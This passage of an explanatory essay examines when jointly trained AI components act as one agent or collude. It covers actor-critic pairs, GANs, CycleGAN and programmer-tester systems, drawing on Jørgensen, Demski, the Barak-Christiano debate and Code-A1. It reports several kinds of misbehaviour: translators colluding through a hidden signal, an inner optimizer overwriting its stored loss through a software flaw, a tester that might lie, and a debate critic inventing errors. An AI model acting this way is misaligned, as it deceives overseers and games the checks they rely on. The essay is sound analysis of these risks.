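For the actor and critic, the coarse model keeps only the action, the state and the reward. When the rewards swap, both the coarse model and the detailed one predict a switch to B. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree however the state and reward mechanisms change. The pair therefore acts as one agent that maximizes reward, although neither component has reward as its utility.

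The proof assumes that the critic rates every action correctly, including actions the actor never takes, but the critic's utility does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, the critic wrongly rated A at 0. Once the actor always chooses B, the critic's prediction is exactly right, so neither can improve alone. This is also an equilibrium, but the pair earns 0.6, while a reward-maximizing agent would earn 1. The one-agent description is therefore accurate only if the critic has learned about the actions the actor does not take.

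The coarse model also cannot represent a change to the critic itself. If someone tampered with the ratings, the actor's behaviour would change in a way the coarse model could not predict.

For this pair, the causal test determines which parts adapt to which mechanisms at a given level of detail, while the abstraction test determines whether a less detailed model would still make the right predictions. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision depends on the variables in the diagram. For example, if a diagram includes the blueprint for a thermometer, the blueprint is the decision, and otherwise the thermometer is.

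### A shared goal is not enough

When a human and a robot share one utility, however, the procedure in *Discovering Agents* assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake that occurs because the example violates one of the procedure's assumptions.

Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two components with a shared utility fail to form one agent. Each component chooses 0 or 1. Their shared utility is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. For two separate components, both choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, because either one would lose by switching alone. The pair does qualify as one agent if each component chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice.

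Gradient training can also reach the worse equilibrium. If each component starts with a one-in-five chance of choosing 1 and follows the gradient of the shared payoff, both learn to choose 0. The shared payoff is, up to sign, a potential function, so the pair is a single optimizer during training. The actor and critic have no potential function, but they behave as one agent when the critic is accurate.

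### Applying the abstraction test to opponents

Jørgensen and colleagues do not apply their test to a zero-sum pair, but a small game shows what would happen if they did. The table gives the first component's payoff, and the second component loses the same amount.

| | Second chooses 0 | Second chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses 0 | 3 | 2 |
| First chooses 1 | 4 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the first component chooses 0 and the second chooses 1, which gives the first a payoff of 2. A single agent that controlled both choices would pick the outcome where this payoff is 4 if it had the first component's utility, or 1 if it had the second's. If its utility were the sum of both components' payoffs, every outcome would be worth zero. Any behaviour would then count as rational, so describing the pair as one agent would not help predict what they do.

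No other utility works in general. We could replace the 4 with any number and the equilibrium would stay the same, because reaching that outcome would require both components to switch at once. A single agent would have to ignore that number. The same argument applies to games where any of the other three outcomes is the equilibrium, so only a utility that rates all outcomes equally fits every case.

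The pair does pass if the coarse model leaves out the second component, as it left out the critic. After its opponent responds, the first component gets a payoff of 2 if it chose 0 and a payoff of 1 if it chose 1. It acts as one agent that maximizes its worst-case payoff, and this description stays correct when the payoffs change, as long as neither component needs to randomize. An ideal GAN also passes if the model leaves out the discriminator, because the generator is then an agent whose goal is to match the data. A valid one-agent description therefore does not show that the components cooperate.

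Both descriptions apply only at equilibrium, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not cover learning, which can cycle. In the smallest GAN, simultaneous training spirals away from the equilibrium.

An analysis that considers only equilibria can also miss cooperation that develops in training. In the two-number model of CycleGAN, the only equilibrium has no hidden signal. The first translator adds nothing, the second amplifies nothing, and changing either one alone cannot lower their shared loss. But this point is a saddle of that loss, so joint training almost always moves away from it, and the translators learn to collude through a hidden signal.

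### Measuring and ruling out collective agency

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group resembles one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from some pollution at home but is harmed by the world's total, and each country sets its pollution level by a vote. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate each change into new preferences for five single agents, one per country. They scored the resemblance by how much this model reduced the error in predicted pollution, compared with assuming nothing had changed.

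The reduction was 95.0 percent when the citizens used a voting system that makes honesty the best policy and maximizes their total utility. It was 88.6 percent when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model did 9.3 percent worse than the baseline.

This is weaker evidence of agency than it seems, because the network received the changes for every citizen in every country, and some set of country preferences can reproduce any five pollution levels. A flexible network could therefore predict well even if the countries did not act like agents. Any model would fail on the random system without information about which citizen was in charge. For the first system, the mathematics separately shows that the one-agent description is exact. The median result needs a stricter test, in which each country's preferences depend only on its own citizens.

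They also prove a result that can rule out collective agency. Suppose the components behind a group's decision follow rules that stay the same whatever happens elsewhere, and the coarse model loses no information about the inputs to that decision. In a strong abstraction, the group's rule is then fixed too, so the group is not an agent in any useful sense. This makes precise Drexler's point that fixed services cannot adapt to another agent's purpose. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help rule out collusion between debaters, but this one does not apply while the debaters are still learning, because their rules are not fixed.

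### Why separately trained parts may fail to coordinate

Abram Demski's 2019 post *Partial Agency* gives a reason to expect that many learning systems will not act as unified agents. Learning often optimizes through some channels of influence and ignores others. For instance, a predictor learns to fit its predictions to the data, but it does not learn to influence the data so that its predictions come true. Ordinary joint training similarly adjusts each component without accounting for how the others will respond.

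For example, suppose a network answers two questions in turn, and its first answer can affect the second question. A manipulative first answer raises the loss on the first question by 0.1 but makes the second question so easy that its loss falls by 1. Training scores each answer separately, so the parameters that produce the manipulation receive only the penalty of 0.1, while those that answer the second question receive the credit for the easier question. Gradient descent therefore weakens the manipulation, even though the manipulation would lower the total loss by 0.9.

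Demski says the parts that benefit without making the sacrifice themselves are like parasites. The manipulation can persist if the same parameters happen to do both jobs, but he considers this fragile. Reinforcement learning gives earlier actions credit for later rewards, so in the example it would strengthen the manipulation.

CycleGAN fits this account because the gradient of the reconstruction loss reached the translator that hid the signal. If a stop-gradient had blocked that path, training would not have rewarded this translator for hiding anything.

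A reader suggested that the effect comes from treating training examples as independent. Demski replied that it also occurs in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every computable hypothesis and does not assume independence. The method scores each hypothesis on its accuracy, whether or not it influenced the actual prediction. A hypothesis can therefore benefit from another hypothesis's manipulation without giving anything up, and eventually displace the one that manipulates. He also gave the example of evolution, where a gene that reduces its rivals' reproduction can spread just as well as one that increases its own, so a population can evolve toward extinction.

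The researcher Wei Dai objected that scoring answers separately limits only how far ahead training optimizes. It does not determine whether the system fits its answers to the data or changes the data to fit its answers. Training might produce an inner optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. If its goal were a low number in the memory location that stores the loss, it would answer well on a wide range of questions. Once capable enough, it might instead output text that exploits a software flaw and overwrites the number. Demski agreed that limiting how far ahead training optimizes does not by itself rule this out.

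Another commenter thought such a goal unlikely, because training favours simple goals and this one requires a detailed model of the computer. Dai answered that simpler goals would do less well on varied data, so enough training might still produce the more complex one.

Demski had already noted in the post that his argument does not exclude inner optimizers. Once one coherent structure plans the whole strategy, other parts may lack the information to exploit it, so all the gradients strengthen that structure. The structure could also give short-sighted answers in training while having longer-term goals. Splitting the losses between components can therefore remove the reward for coordination without preventing an optimizer from forming inside one of them. Demski calls these ideas rough intuitions, and he did not test them experimentally.

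### AI programmers and AI testers

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that advanced AI will not gain control through elaborate long-term strategy. In the discussion after the essay's publication in November 2022, Barak and Christiano debated the case of a company that uses AI to develop software.

Barak expected such a company to use separate systems to write, test and evaluate code, each with its own short-term, measurable goal. Training would reward the tester for finding bugs and the programmer for avoiding them. He thought joint training could lead to a bad equilibrium, as in a GAN, but described this problem as well understood.

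Christiano agreed that companies would probably use many AI systems to check one another's work, and was willing to assume that each would pursue short-term goals. But he worried that a tester rewarded for reporting serious problems would lie if it could get away with it. Other systems would then have to argue about whether its reports were misleading, and people would have to judge disputes they did not understand. He compared this to a layperson judging a dispute between two senior Amazon engineers. He also thought it unrealistic to train the systems separately and hope they would work well together, and he disputed that the dynamics of joint training were well understood, even for GANs.

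Barak clarified that he had meant only that the problem was well known, not that anyone had solved it. He accepted that a model and its supervisor can drift together toward bad outputs. He also said he would not simply deploy a programmer and a tester in a zero-sum game scored by the number of bugs found. He wanted concrete measures people could check, such as whether new code makes a website faster.

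Christiano and Barak still differed over how far such checks would go. Christiano was fairly optimistic about this kind of mutual checking but thought it hard to defend 99 percent confidence that there would be no problem. Barak declined to give probabilities. Christiano also warned that if developers discovered tampering late and trained against it, they could teach the systems to pursue longer-term goals. Demski's argument supports this concern, since extending credit assignment over time also rewards coordination over time.

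Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) have since trained a pair much like this one. In *Code-A1*, a programmer and a tester start from the same language model but are trained as separate networks. The tester reads each program and writes five tests, with an expected output for each. The system checks the tests against a reference solution, corrects wrong outputs, and discards tests that crash or repeat others. The programmer's reward is the share of tests it passes, including tests that earlier programs failed. Half of the tester's reward depends on how many of its tests are valid, and the other half rises as the programmer fails more of the new tests. The rewards are not zero-sum, but they move in opposite directions as the programmer passes more of the new tests, so the pair has no potential function.

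The table shows the programmer's average accuracy, in percent, on three coding benchmarks.

| Parameters | Untrained | Trained on human-written tests | One model in both roles | Separate programmer and tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

The separate pair did best at every model size, though by small margins. Its tester needed both parts of its reward. With the smallest model, removing the reward for validity made training unstable and reduced a combined score for test quality from 7.14 to 3.94. Removing the reward for exposing bugs led to trivial tests.

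Wang and colleagues argue that a single model writing both programs and tests would collude with itself if it could read its programs while testing them, because the reward for passing would outweigh the penalty for writing easy tests. Their comparison prevented the single model from reading its programs, so the results do not show whether it would have colluded. Demski's argument suggests that collusion depends on how training assigns credit. If training credits each test with only the tester's reward, an easy test is penalised and the program gets the benefit. Training would favour easy tests only if it pooled the two rewards.

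These results support Barak's view that opposed, short-term rewards can produce better software. They do not answer Christiano's main concern, because the reference solution removes the tester's opportunity to lie. CURE, the system in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), needs no reference program in its main setting, but it also relies on an outside standard, using known correct tests to judge both the code and the new tests. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that training without a reference program can still involve reference supervision. When only a weakened judge checked the critic in the DeepMind debate experiments, the critic invented errors, much as Christiano had feared.

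Joint training may matter less for the programmer than for the tester. Wang and colleagues used the finished 1.5-billion-parameter tester to write a fixed set of tests, then trained a new programmer on them. The new programmer reached 56.75 percent, almost the same as the 56.95 percent reached by the one trained against a changing opponent.

The trained opponents can also work together. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the researchers had the programmer write several solutions and used the tester to choose the best one, which raised accuracy from 66.15 to 67.81 percent. Accuracy with an untrained tester was 67.45 percent, so most of the improvement came from having several solutions to choose from. Neither model had trained for this joint task, and their common purpose came from how the researchers combined them.
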